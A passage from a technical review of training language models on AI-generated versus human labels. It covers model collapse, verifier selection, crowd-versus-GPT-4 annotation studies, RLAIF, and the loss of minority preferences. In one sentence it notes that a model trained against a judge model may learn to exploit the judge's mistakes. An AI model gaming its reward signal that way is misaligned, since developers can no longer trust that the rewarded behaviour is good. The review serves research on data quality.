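Taori and Hashimoto also tried to make beam search behave more like sampling by training the model for five times as many passes, so that it overfitted its data. The final count of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, which supports their explanation. But perplexity on unseen text rose from 32 to 599, so overfitting is a poor practical fix.

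### Regression on regenerated labels

Linear regression makes it possible to calculate the effect of a label loop on accuracy exactly. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, start from inputs x, each a list of d numbers, with true labels y = x·w plus random noise of variance σ². A model estimates the d weights in w from T examples by least squares. It then labels T inputs with its own predictions plus fresh noise, and the next model learns from those labels alone. Gerstgrasser and colleagues added the case where each model learns from all the labels so far. For independent, standard normal inputs and at least d + 2 examples a round, the expected squared error of the nth model, beyond the noise that nobody can predict, is

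$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\; n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The first model (n = 1) learns from real labels, so both formulas give it the same error, which is 0.1 when σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. By the tenth model, the error is 1.0 if each new set of labels replaces the last and 0.155 if the labels accumulate. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 0.165. If the predictable part of the labels also has variance 1, the tenth model under replacement is no better than always predicting zero.

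The squares in the sum explain the difference. In round i, the newest labels make up 1/i of the accumulated data, so their noise moves the weights 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The error under accumulation still rises by up to 64%, which counts as collapse under only some of the definitions Schaeffer and colleagues collected.

All the damage in these formulas comes from the noise that the model adds to its predictions. If it used its best prediction as the label, the next least-squares fit would recover exactly the same weights, so the loop would change nothing. In the nurse example, best guesses did the harm and random labels were safe, because that example measures variation among labels rather than the accuracy of predictions. Best guesses preserve what a model predicts but remove the variation, while sampled labels preserve the variation but make the predictions a little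 worse each round. Lost variation matters more to a developer who needs to know how many people would object to an answer than to one who needs the right dose of a drug.

Training on noise-free labels still loses information when there are fewer examples than weights. Least squares then has many solutions that fit the labels exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights, which discards any part of w that the examples don't determine. Dohmatob and colleagues show that if T is half of d and every round uses new inputs, the squared size of the weights halves each round, so about 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds and the predictions approach zero. If the inputs stay the same, it halves only once.

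More labels don't make up for a poor labeller. In the example above, a student trained on unlimited labels from the first model would still have that model's error of 0.1. According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), mixing in real labels generally doesn't remove the damage either, unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. This is consistent with the result that accumulating labels limits the error but doesn't eliminate it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues expect that if one model in their networks starts out much worse than the others, any model that learns from it will collapse, whatever the shape of the network.

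### Choosing variables with generated labels

Poor labels can also do harm before anyone fits a final model. In genetics, a researcher may have thousands of candidate variables and only a few dozen samples. Screening, a common first step, ranks the variables by how strongly each is related to the label and keeps the top few. If a model supplied the labels, screening ranks the variables by how strongly each is related to that model's predictions.

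Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, analyse what happens to this ranking when each round's model labels data for the next. Their labelling model has r examples for p variables, with r smaller than p. If the variables are uncorrelated, each round multiplies the average signal by r/p. With 500 examples and 1,000 variables, 0.1% of it remains after ten rounds. Eventually screening does no better than drawing variables at random. If 3 of the 1,000 variables matter and the screen keeps 100, it has about one chance in 1,000 of keeping all three. Zhang and Chen prove that no other method of picking 100 variables using labels from these late rounds can do better in the worst case, because the labels no longer carry information about the original weights.

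Correlation between variables makes the problem worse, because an irrelevant variable can rank above a relevant one. When that happens, a larger sample only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Using real labels at the final stage does not help, because the final model cannot use a variable that the screen has removed.

The team tested three screening methods on a dataset with 71 samples and 4,088 gene measurements, using a nonlinear model to relabel the samples. With all three, the selected genes drifted away from those that would have been selected using real labels, and predictions got worse even when the final model trained on real labels. Keeping real labels for half the samples helped. Accumulating every earlier batch gave the lowest error when the final model had to train on the labels available, although one of the three methods was still rather unstable in which genes it selected.

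Even with accumulation, in the simplest version of the theory, the pooled labels converge on what could be learned from the first batch of real labels. If an important variable ranked too low in that batch, more rounds will not correct the ranking.

### What a computed label can tell us

A short argument about information accounts for much of this. Let x be an item to label, D the past data, J the judgement that a new person would give, and L a model's label. If the model computes L from x and D, with at most some random numbers of its own, then

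$$P(J \mid x, D, L) = P(J \mid x, D)$$

The model's label gives no further information about the new person's judgement to anyone who knows the item and the past data and has drawn every conclusion that follows from them.

Suppose ten people have compared two answers and seven preferred A. If an eleventh person prefers B, support for A falls to 7 in 11, or 64%. Suppose a developer instead collects 100 labels from a model that knows only the ten judgements. If the model always gives the more likely answer, A will have 107 of 110 votes, or 97%. If the model samples answers according to their probabilities, A's share stays near 70%, but the apparent standard error falls from 14 percentage points to 4. The first method overstates support for A and the second makes the estimate look more precise than it is, because both count the same ten people many times over.

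The equation is certain once its premises hold, but they are strict, and useful labels can get around them in several ways.

A label can teach a student by giving it the result of a computation. For example, a matrix completely determines its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe how it stretches space, so a label that lists them adds no information to the matrix. A student that can't yet calculate eigenvalues can still learn a lot from that label. Similarly, in distillation, the teacher may have seen no more evidence than the student but has extracted more from it.

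New inputs can help even when no person labels them. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* (2020) analyses a classifier that learns to separate two groups and then retrains on its own labels for fresh points. Retraining improves the classifier if there is a gap between the groups, because the unlabelled points show where the gap lies. If there is no gap, its predictions do not change. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020) proves a similar result for a broader range of models. A student trained to fit imperfect labels can still predict the true ones accurately, provided that it treats similar inputs alike and that the examples in each class are connected closely enough for correct labels to spread among them. Images of cats and dogs plausibly form such clusters, but it is much less clear that examples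 of good and bad advice do.

Gains can also come from averaging. If 70% of people prefer A, one new person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, while a model that has learned from many people may agree with it almost always. The model's label can therefore be more useful than one extra human label for estimating the majority view, although it contains nothing new about the other 30%. Repeating the process eventually undoes the benefit. In regression with more weights than examples, *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that error falls and then rises over the rounds, as self-labelling first removes noise and then erases the signal. The paper also derives a way to choose the stopping point without a separate test set.

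Finally, the equation no longer applies if the labelling model uses information other than x and D, for example by running a program or searching a database. A label based on a failed software test can help predict what an expert would say about the code, since the expert would care about the failure too.

### Checking generated labels

An outside check can add new information even when a model wrote every candidate label. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) first trained a small transformer on the eigenvalue task, using 200,000 five-by-five matrices with the correct answers. Its single best attempt came within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of new matrices. The model could often produce an accurate answer without being able to pick it out. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable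 was that accurate in only 19.2%.

Selection doesn't have to be perfect to exploit this. Suppose a model labels items as one of two classes and is wrong with probability p. A verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones among those it keeps if (1 − p)φ > pψ, or equivalently if

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

If the verifier keeps everything, p* is 0.5. If it keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones, p* is 0.75. A model that is wrong 70% of the time then still yields a usable dataset, because out of every 100 labels, the verifier keeps 27 correct ones and 21 wrong ones. In Feng and colleagues' idealised setting, with unlimited data, a student trained on these labels, 56% of which are correct, becomes perfectly accurate. If the labelling model's error rate is above p*, the student instead learns the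 exact opposite of the truth.

Real datasets are finite, and mistakes seldom fit the theory's assumptions. In simulations with a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples worked better than training on more. One likely reason is that the verifier systematically accepted certain kinds of mistakes, which a larger sample cannot average away.

The team tested the theory on a transformer, again using eigenvalues. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the model that had generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. A new model could match the original with p* at about 0.65, equivalent to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about half of the wrong ones.

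The check helped a fresh model more than it helped the model that generated the answers. On a looser test that allowed errors of 2%, the original model scored 66%. Its score fell to 61.6% after further training on its own unchecked answers, and to 61.8% after training only on the answers that passed the check, possibly because the check mostly kept problems the model could already solve. Training on the results of the 50-candidate search, which could include right answers to problems the model usually got wrong, raised the score to 74.1%.

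Feng and colleagues also studied a less tidy task, news summarisation. They fine-tuned Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers compared ways of selecting among its summaries for further training. Selecting those that shared the most words with the professional summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth by this measure produced a better model than training on the full set of professional summaries. The method still relied on the human summaries, however, because the researchers used them to choose which generated ones to keep.

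Selection by Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries itself, did about as well as choosing at random. Selection by Llama-2 of its own most probable summaries did better, and the student trained on them outperformed the original model. Being better at a task evidently doesn't make a model a better judge of another model's attempts at it. Feng's team suggests that Llama-2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, and that the gain also came from new articles, which the original model had not trained on. The team recommends estimating p* on a sample with known answers before training.

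In both experiments the researchers could check the model's outputs, using arithmetic for the eigenvalues and professional summaries for the news. No calculation can settle which of two replies is kinder or more respectful. A developer can ask people to choose, which adds new human judgement to the data, or can use a judge model. But if the judge has only the replies and past preference labels to work from, its verdict adds no further information about what a new person would prefer, and a model trained against it may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

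## Experiments that compare human and AI labels on the same task

Researchers can compare human and AI labels by having people and models label the same items and checking the labels, or by training one model on each set of labels and comparing the resulting models. Both methods require a judgment about what counts as correct, and in several of the best-known experiments a model helped make that judgment.

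### How accurate the labels are

*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT, then a few months old, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. The texts were 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation on social media. ChatGPT and the workers followed the same written instructions to judge whether a text was relevant, assign it to one of six topics, identify its stance on a US internet law, and say how it framed the issue, in one task by choosing among fourteen frames. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers. Each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the price of a worker's.

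The accuracy figures measure agreement with trained political science students, and count only texts on which two students agreed. The students agreed on about 79% of texts, so the figures leave out roughly a fifth of them, presumably the most ambiguous. Even on the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy at judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83%, so it beat the workers partly because they did badly. Gilardi and his co-authors also stressed that two runs of ChatGPT agreed on 91% to 97% of texts, more than the students did. This consistency is weak evidence of quality, because a program that gave every text the same label would agree with itself 100% of the time.

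Turkopticon, a workers' group that campaigns for better conditions on Mechanical Turk, responded with a statement called *Beware the Hype*. The group objected that the draft covered only tweets, that it had not passed peer review, and that ChatGPT itself depends on people who check its output. The published version addressed the first two objections by adding news articles and going through journal review. Turkopticon's more interesting complaint is that people who post tasks often blame workers for poor results when the fault lies in how they designed the task.

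He, Huang and colleagues (2024) in effect tested that complaint in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They thought earlier comparisons had managed the crowd badly, for example by never removing careless workers and by judging workers one at a time instead of combining their answers. For their own test, they cut 200 biomedical abstracts, too recent to be in the model's training data, into 3,177 segments. They had 415 workers sort the segments into background, purpose, method, finding and other. Each segment received 20 labels through each of two interfaces, for 127,080 labels in all. After every batch, the team checked the work and barred the weakest workers from later batches.

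With the better interface, a simple majority vote was right only 44% of the time. Most individual workers were right on just 20% to 30% of segments, so the careful ones were outnumbered. The best remedy was a method called one-coin Dawid-Skene, which estimates each worker's accuracy a from the pattern of agreement between workers. It assumes that a worker is equally accurate on every category and spreads mistakes evenly over the others. With five categories, the worker's vote then deserves the weight

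$$\log\frac{4a}{1-a}$$

A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 2.77, one who is right 30% of the time gets 0.54, and one who guesses at random gets zero. One worker at 80% can therefore outvote five at 30%. The team used this method and also threw out every label from the barred workers. Neither step alone raised accuracy above 52%, but together they raised it to 81.5%, compared with 83.6% for GPT-4.

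So the same crowd could look very poor or nearly as good as GPT-4, depending on how the researchers processed its labels, which supports Turkopticon's point. The 81.5% somewhat overstates the crowd's accuracy, because the researchers picked the best of 48 combinations of interface, cleaning rule and voting method after seeing the correct answers. GPT-4 also cost about a ninth as much per complete set of labels, at $122 for ten sets against $4,508 for forty from the crowd.

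Adding GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker raised accuracy to 87.5% with one-coin Dawid-Skene and 87.0% with a similar method. Every other combination of interface and voting method made the mixture less accurate than GPT-4 alone, and a majority vote lowered its accuracy to below 60%. The gain came mainly from the findings category, where GPT-4 recognised 78% of cases and the weighted crowd recognised 85%. GPT-4 did better in every other category. Mixing labels helped because the two sources made different mistakes and the voting method could estimate which workers were reliable.

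The study scored labels against those of one person, a pathologist and co-author who had helped write the labelling scheme. Another author who knew the scheme well agreed with her on only 85.9% of segments. At that level of agreement, a two-point difference in scores may reflect how closely labellers think like the pathologist more than how accurate they are. The team examined 200 segments on which GPT-4 disagreed with her and judged 41% of them ambiguous.

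Studies from 2026 compare models with trained annotators, and the results vary greatly with the task. *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* examined how speakers structure a story. Agreement was 0.794 between the best model and human annotators, and 0.872 between humans. Having the model label first and people check its work cut annotation time by about 65%. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* found agreement on evaluative language too low to trust either human or model labels for training a classifier.

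*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. Two experts spent six months labelling the strategies that tutors use in recorded sessions, settling their disagreements and refining their written instructions. When language models followed the finished instructions, their combined labels matched the experts' consensus only 57.8% of the time.

The team then had six models label 6,595 new remarks using the experts' earliest draft of the instructions. The experts labelled the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their choices. A language model used these labels and explanations to rewrite the instructions, which raised accuracy to 64.9% and took a few more hours of the experts' time. When automatic methods revised the draft without any correct labels to learn from, accuracy fell below that of the original draft. Evidently the models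 lacked, among other things, information about how the experts decided between labels, which only the experts could provide.

### Training on each kind of label

Label accuracy doesn't settle how good a student model will be, because random mistakes average out in training and consistent ones don't.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared the trained models. The Google team took pairs of answers that people had already judged. The answers were summaries of Reddit posts or replies in conversations that test helpfulness or harmlessness. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 judged the same pairs. Because it tended to favour an answer for its position, the team showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, then used each to train the smallest version of PaLM 2.

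Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 63% and 64%. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels in 50% of the summary comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness ones, and neither result was distinguishable from a tie. It did better on harmlessness, where raters judged 88% of its answers harmless, against 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model. The team estimated that the AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as the human ones.

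This is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for a round of training on everyday tasks, although the team still relied on several thousand human labels to find the judge's best prompt for each task. The harmlessness result is also hard to interpret. The human labels came from an earlier project at Anthropic, whose annotators may have had a different idea of harmlessness from the people who rated the final answers. Bai and colleagues had much the same problem with Constitutional AI.

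Raters can also disagree firmly with one another and still produce a tie. Or a tie may mean that neither set of labels helped much. On another dataset, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from either kind after correcting for answer length. Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone, though the team thought other ways of combining them might.

A judge no larger than the student could still improve it. When the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries, people preferred the resulting model to the starting one 68% of the time. In another variant, the small judge rated each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. The reward was the average of the ten scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gave 7.5. Models trained this way beat their starting points 74% of the time on summaries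 and 66% on helpfulness. In the helpfulness test, the judge and the student began as the same model, so that model was apparently more reliable at recognising good answers than at writing them.

### Sending only some pairs to people

Later researchers have tried to focus human effort where AI labels are likely to be wrong. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) began with labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o for two of the datasets that Lee's team used, Anthropic's conversations and the Reddit summaries. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to score the same pairs. If the answer that GPT-4o chose gets a much higher reward than the other, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If it gets a much lower reward, the label contradicts the pattern, and the procedure reverses it. People label the pairs near the cutoff for reversal, where the reward model's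 scores are less informative.

The next reward model trains on the labels that look reliable and on the human labels, with each human label counted four times. This cycle repeats on a quarter of the data, and then the last reward model labels the whole dataset. In total, the procedure used human labels for 6% of the conversation pairs and 7% of the summary pairs.

The team trained a small model on the final labels and on several alternatives. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the one it gave before preference training.

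| Source of the labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for targeted pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human labels, after a reward model reversed some | 55.7 | 60.2 |
| Human labels as collected | 51.0 | 59.4 |

The paper's main finding is that targeted labelling beat fully human labelling with a fraction of the effort. That comparison uses the fourth row. The experiment took its human labels from the existing datasets instead of using new annotators. The team considered those datasets full of mistakes, so they trained a reward model on all the human labels and reversed the ones it disagreed with, which were 25% of the labels for conversations and 20% for summaries. They then treated the altered labels as the correct answers, both for the all-human comparison and whenever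 the procedure asked for a person's opinion.

The comparison also relied on a model to judge the final answers. This was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team chose over GPT-4 because judges can favour text from related models. With the original human labels, the win rates were only 1.8 and 0.2 points above those for GPT-4o's labels. Each win rate is based on about 4,000 prompts and has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish the original human labels from AI ones. On conversations, the altered human labels beat GPT-4o's by 6.5 points, but 4.7 of those points came from the alterations.

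The alterations may also have made the targeting look more efficient than it would be in practice. The correct labels were, by construction, ones that a reward model could predict, and the procedure searches for labels that a reward model can't predict. Real annotators would reintroduce some of the mistakes that the team had removed. The advantage over random selection is easier to trust because both methods used the same number of labels from the same source.

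Hybrid routing divides the work in advance, sending selected comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, build on work by Miranda and colleagues (2025) that trains a model on such a mixture. They estimate how wrong each AI label would be before asking anyone. If the labelling model gives probability p that a person prefers answer A, and three other models give an average probability μ, the expected squared error is

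$$\mu(1-p)^2 + (1-\mu)p^2$$

If the labelling model outputs 0.9, the expected error is 0.09 when the others also output 0.9, but 0.57 when they output 0.3. If the labelling model outputs 0.5, the expected error is always 0.25, whatever the others output. The method therefore sends confident but disputed labels to a person before it sends uncertain labels. It can also give extra weight to people whose preferences the AI labels represent badly, or to a group that the developer wants to prioritise.

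With that weighting, and correct labels for 20% of the comparisons, the trained model closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training on AI labels alone and training on correct labels alone. The gap was in how well the model predicted preferences, which were synthetic and attached to written profiles of imaginary people. The experiment is a fair test of how to divide a budget, but it involved no human judgement. The formula also doesn't detect mistakes that the models share. If all four models give a probability of 0.9 and the true probability is 0.2, the estimated error is 0.09 but the real error is 0.65, so the comparison is unlikely to reach a person.

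### Human labels made with AI help

The largest of these experiments is by the Chinese developer Skywork. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs of answers from public datasets and kept 26 million to train reward models. People verified fewer than 500,000 of them. Fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper, together checked 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for nine months, which suggests they verified closer to 100,000.

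In each of eight rounds, the team tested a reward model on the verified pairs and, for each pair it failed on, retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs. A group of language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt, and the team trained the next reward model on those labels. Finally, the team used two reward models, one trained only on verified labels, to help sort the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

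In an early version of the project, reward models trained on the curated data, including pairs whose labels the process had reversed, reached an average benchmark score of 83.0 after eight rounds. The score was 74.5 when language models and a reward model curated the data without human guidance. Adding the uncurated data gave a score of 72.2. In a separate test of one round, filtering by language models alone improved the score by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3.

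The human annotators had help, which makes their apparent win less clear. They could consult search engines and leading chatbots, and for code they had a language model run the program and check it. They could not rely entirely on a model and remained responsible for the verdict, so Liu and colleagues "still consider this process 'human annotation.'" Like models on their own, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added little, raising the score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had notes written by language models about what to look for in each pair, and to 3.2 with the full set of tools.

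The team also had several kinds of labeller redo the verified pairs, and counted how often each matched the original label.

| Labeller | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

People made the original labels with help from language models, so the methods in the last two rows are closer to how those labels were made than unaided people are. This may explain some of the 12-point gap on objective questions. In the first two rows, any bias would favor the language models, yet they trail people by 6 points on objective questions and by 13 on subjective ones, which often have no single right answer.

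The labels in the benchmarks behind the 83.0 also come from several sources. Some benchmarks have answers that anyone can check, such as mathematics problems and code that must pass tests. One records people's votes, and another uses GPT-4 ratings that people then verified. Because so few of these labels came directly from people, the team also tested its final models on a private set of human judgements. The best model tested on that set agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o.

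### Why one round can't stand in for many

Lee's experiment and the RLTHF win rates each measure what happens when one student learns from one set of labels. They don't show what would happen over repeated rounds of labeling and training. In the regression example with regenerated labels, the way the loop handled its labels made no difference to the first model's error, but it determined whether the tenth model's error was the same as the first's, ten times as large, or somewhere in between.

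Small preferences can also compound. Suppose a judge prefers answers with a harmless mannerism 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a reward lead of about 0.2. If reinforcement learning with β = 0.1 reaches its ideal result, it multiplies the odds of the mannerism by e², or about 7.4. A mannerism that starts in 1% of answers would then appear in 7% after one round, and raters comparing the two models might not notice the change. If each round starts from the last model and uses a judge with the same preference, the share reaches 36% after the second round and 80% after the third.

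Repeated rounds also change the answers that need labelling. A reward model learns from answers the model gave before training, and Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes "stale" as the new model's answers grow different from those. They have a judge score answers directly instead, which removes the outdated reward model, but the judge still has to rate kinds of answers on which nobody has compared its ratings with people's.

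Two of the experiments ran for several rounds without people. RLTHF used a cheaper version of GPT-4o for the first labels. Without human labelling, accuracy stayed close to 75% on both datasets for five rounds, compared with a rise to 87.7% on the conversations and 83.7% on the summaries when human labels were included. Skywork's version without human guidance improved by about four points over eight rounds, with most of the gain coming by the fifth to seventh. Performance didn't collapse in either experiment, but both used fixed sets of answers and changed only the judgements of them from round to round, so no model had to judge answers written by later versions of itself.

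## Experiments on what is lost when one model stands in for many people

Most of the comparisons so far scored each label against one correct answer, but much preference data has no such answer. If 60 out of 100 people prefer one reply and 40 prefer the other, a model that always picks the first agrees with the majority, but its labels don't show that 40 people preferred the second.

### When disagreement is information

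Annotators disagree for several reasons, and only some of their disagreements are worth preserving. A tired worker may click the wrong button. Two careful workers may read a vague instruction differently, or they may understand the question and want different things.

Careless mistakes are the easiest cause of disagreement to rule out. Suppose five people label an item they would all agree on if they paid attention, and each slips 5% of the time. At least one will dissent on 23% of such items, but two or more will dissent on only about 2%. A lone dissenter is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, and a second makes carelessness a much less likely explanation. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) use this kind of filter in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* and cite several earlier analyses that trace most disagreement to ambiguity and context.

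Researchers can detect vague instructions by rewriting them and checking whether agreement improves. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) did this in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* for a task on whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics. With clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, Krippendorff's alpha among three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Much of their earlier disagreement had therefore come from the instructions.

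Real differences in labels tend to depend on who the annotators are. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) uses a dataset in which people rated the offensiveness of Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Annotators under 30 gave the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?" a 5, while most of those aged 50 and over gave it a 1, so an average of 3 would match almost nobody's rating.

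### How a 60/40 split disappears

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, training adjusts a reward model until its predicted win rates match the human ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this happens when

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A larger gap would fit worse because it raises the penalty on labels from the 40% who chose B. At a gap of 3, the average penalty per label is 1.25, compared with 0.67 at the best gap.

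If a model instead labels every such pair A, the penalty keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5, so no finite gap is best. Real training still stops at some gap, but that gap depends on the number of training steps and on what the reward model has learned from other pairs, and no longer on how many people prefer B. This is the same mistake as labelling every ambiguous photograph "nurse". The labelling model could avoid it by giving a label of 0.6 instead of A, but only if it knew that the figure was 0.6.

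Human labels don't fully protect the 40% either, because reinforcement learning can amplify a mild preference, as it did with the lighthouse stories. If the starting model writes A and B equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.1, the training objective is best satisfied when the model writes A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes this effect as raising the population's preferences to the 10th or even the 100th power. But the split is still preserved in the reward gap of 0.41 learned from human labels, so a developer who wanted 60/40 output could get it by setting β to 1. If every training label favors A, no setting of β recovers the split except by accident.

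Setting β to 1 works only if the starting model is balanced. Suppose the starting model writes B 1% of the time and 60% of people prefer B. Even perfectly optimized training would then produce B in only 1.5% of answers. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the trained model stops expressing an opinion because the starting model almost never expressed it.

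### Asking a model how people will divide

Ni's team tested whether models can estimate the share of human annotators who would say yes. They used five datasets covering hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies, and models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. In one version, the model stated the share directly. In the other, it gave the most likely human label ten times, with some randomness, and the researchers counted the answers.

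On items that had divided people, asking a model to state the share of people who would choose each answer came closer to the human split than sampling its answers repeatedly in 98% of 120 matched comparisons. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label 72% of the time. Repeated samples evidently reflect how sure the model is of the majority answer, so it can choose A nearly every time even when it expects only 60% of people to do so.

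Reasoning models, which were trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, did worse on the divisive items than ordinary chat models built on the same base, winning 18% of 50 comparisons. In a sample of 40 cases, the reasoning models' outputs usually relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the chat models' outputs took people's differing backgrounds into account. Having a chat model reason briefly before answering helped.

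On every divisive item, the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, so always predicting an even split would have been off by at most 17 percentage points. For chatbot preferences, the best prompted model was off by 18 points on average. A much smaller model that the team trained on human labels was off by only 9, but this may be mainly because its predictions stayed near 50%. On a random sample of the same data, its predictions of which pairs would divide people had a correlation of 0.00 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.23 for the best prompted model. Human labels helped more clearly on hate speech, where the better of two small trained models had a correlation of 0.55 and the best prompted model had 0.46.

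Judge models and reward models are also less reliable on contested answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs. Scores from six reward models and four judges followed the average human rating much less closely where the annotators disagreed. Some of that drop is probably an artefact, because averages of divided ratings tend to bunch near the middle of the scale, which lowers even a good judge's correlation with them.

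The paper is better known for its claim that different models write strikingly similar text. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the paper lacked a fair baseline, since 20% to 32% of replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas also passed its threshold for similarity. Their critique does not affect the results on ratings.

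### Whose answers, and whether a persona helps

Mehrotra's team studied which people a model's ratings resemble. They tested eight models, reporting mainly on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each age group, they compared the average rating with an estimate built from the model's labels, and checked whether the interval around the estimate contained the group's true average. With a sound method, it should do so at least 90% of the time.

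For offensiveness, the intervals from GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt succeeded 12% of the time. Persona prompting, which tells the model to answer as a member of the group in question, raised this to 13%, but never succeeded for people aged 35 to 49. Adding a few labelled examples helped more, but the success rate still reached only 53%. The rates were low partly because a large supply of model labels narrows the interval without moving its centre. The errors were also large, especially for people aged 50 and over, whose average was missed by more than 24 percentage points in every version that relied on the model alone. On politeness, the model did much better overall but was again least accurate for the oldest group.

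### Panels of models

If one model has one point of view, several models might supply several. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. If k judges' errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth roughly this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

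Nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine models contradicted the human majority on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Rewording the prompt or sampling more randomly made no difference, and having the models reason first lowered the figure to 1.9. Using models from different developers didn't help much either, since the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, though this treats annotators as interchangeable.

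A panel can be useful even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had only about 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any single member. In Kohli's tests, however, the best single judge matched or beat the panel.

Accuracy is also a different goal from reproducing the spread of human answers. In Kohli's data, disagreement within the panel had a correlation of only 0.30 with disagreement among people. Nakamura and colleagues got a more useful signal from 13 models. On a scale where 0 means that all the models agree and 0.5 means that they split evenly, disagreement averaged about 0.08 where three human coders were unanimous and 0.24 or more where they weren't. A panel can therefore help a developer find the items that will divide people, but it is much less reliable for estimating how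 many people take each side. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judge models tend to agree with one another more than people do, which can hide disagreement on contested subjects such as hate speech.

### What happens when annotators see a model's suggestions

A common compromise is to let a model propose labels and have people check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations.

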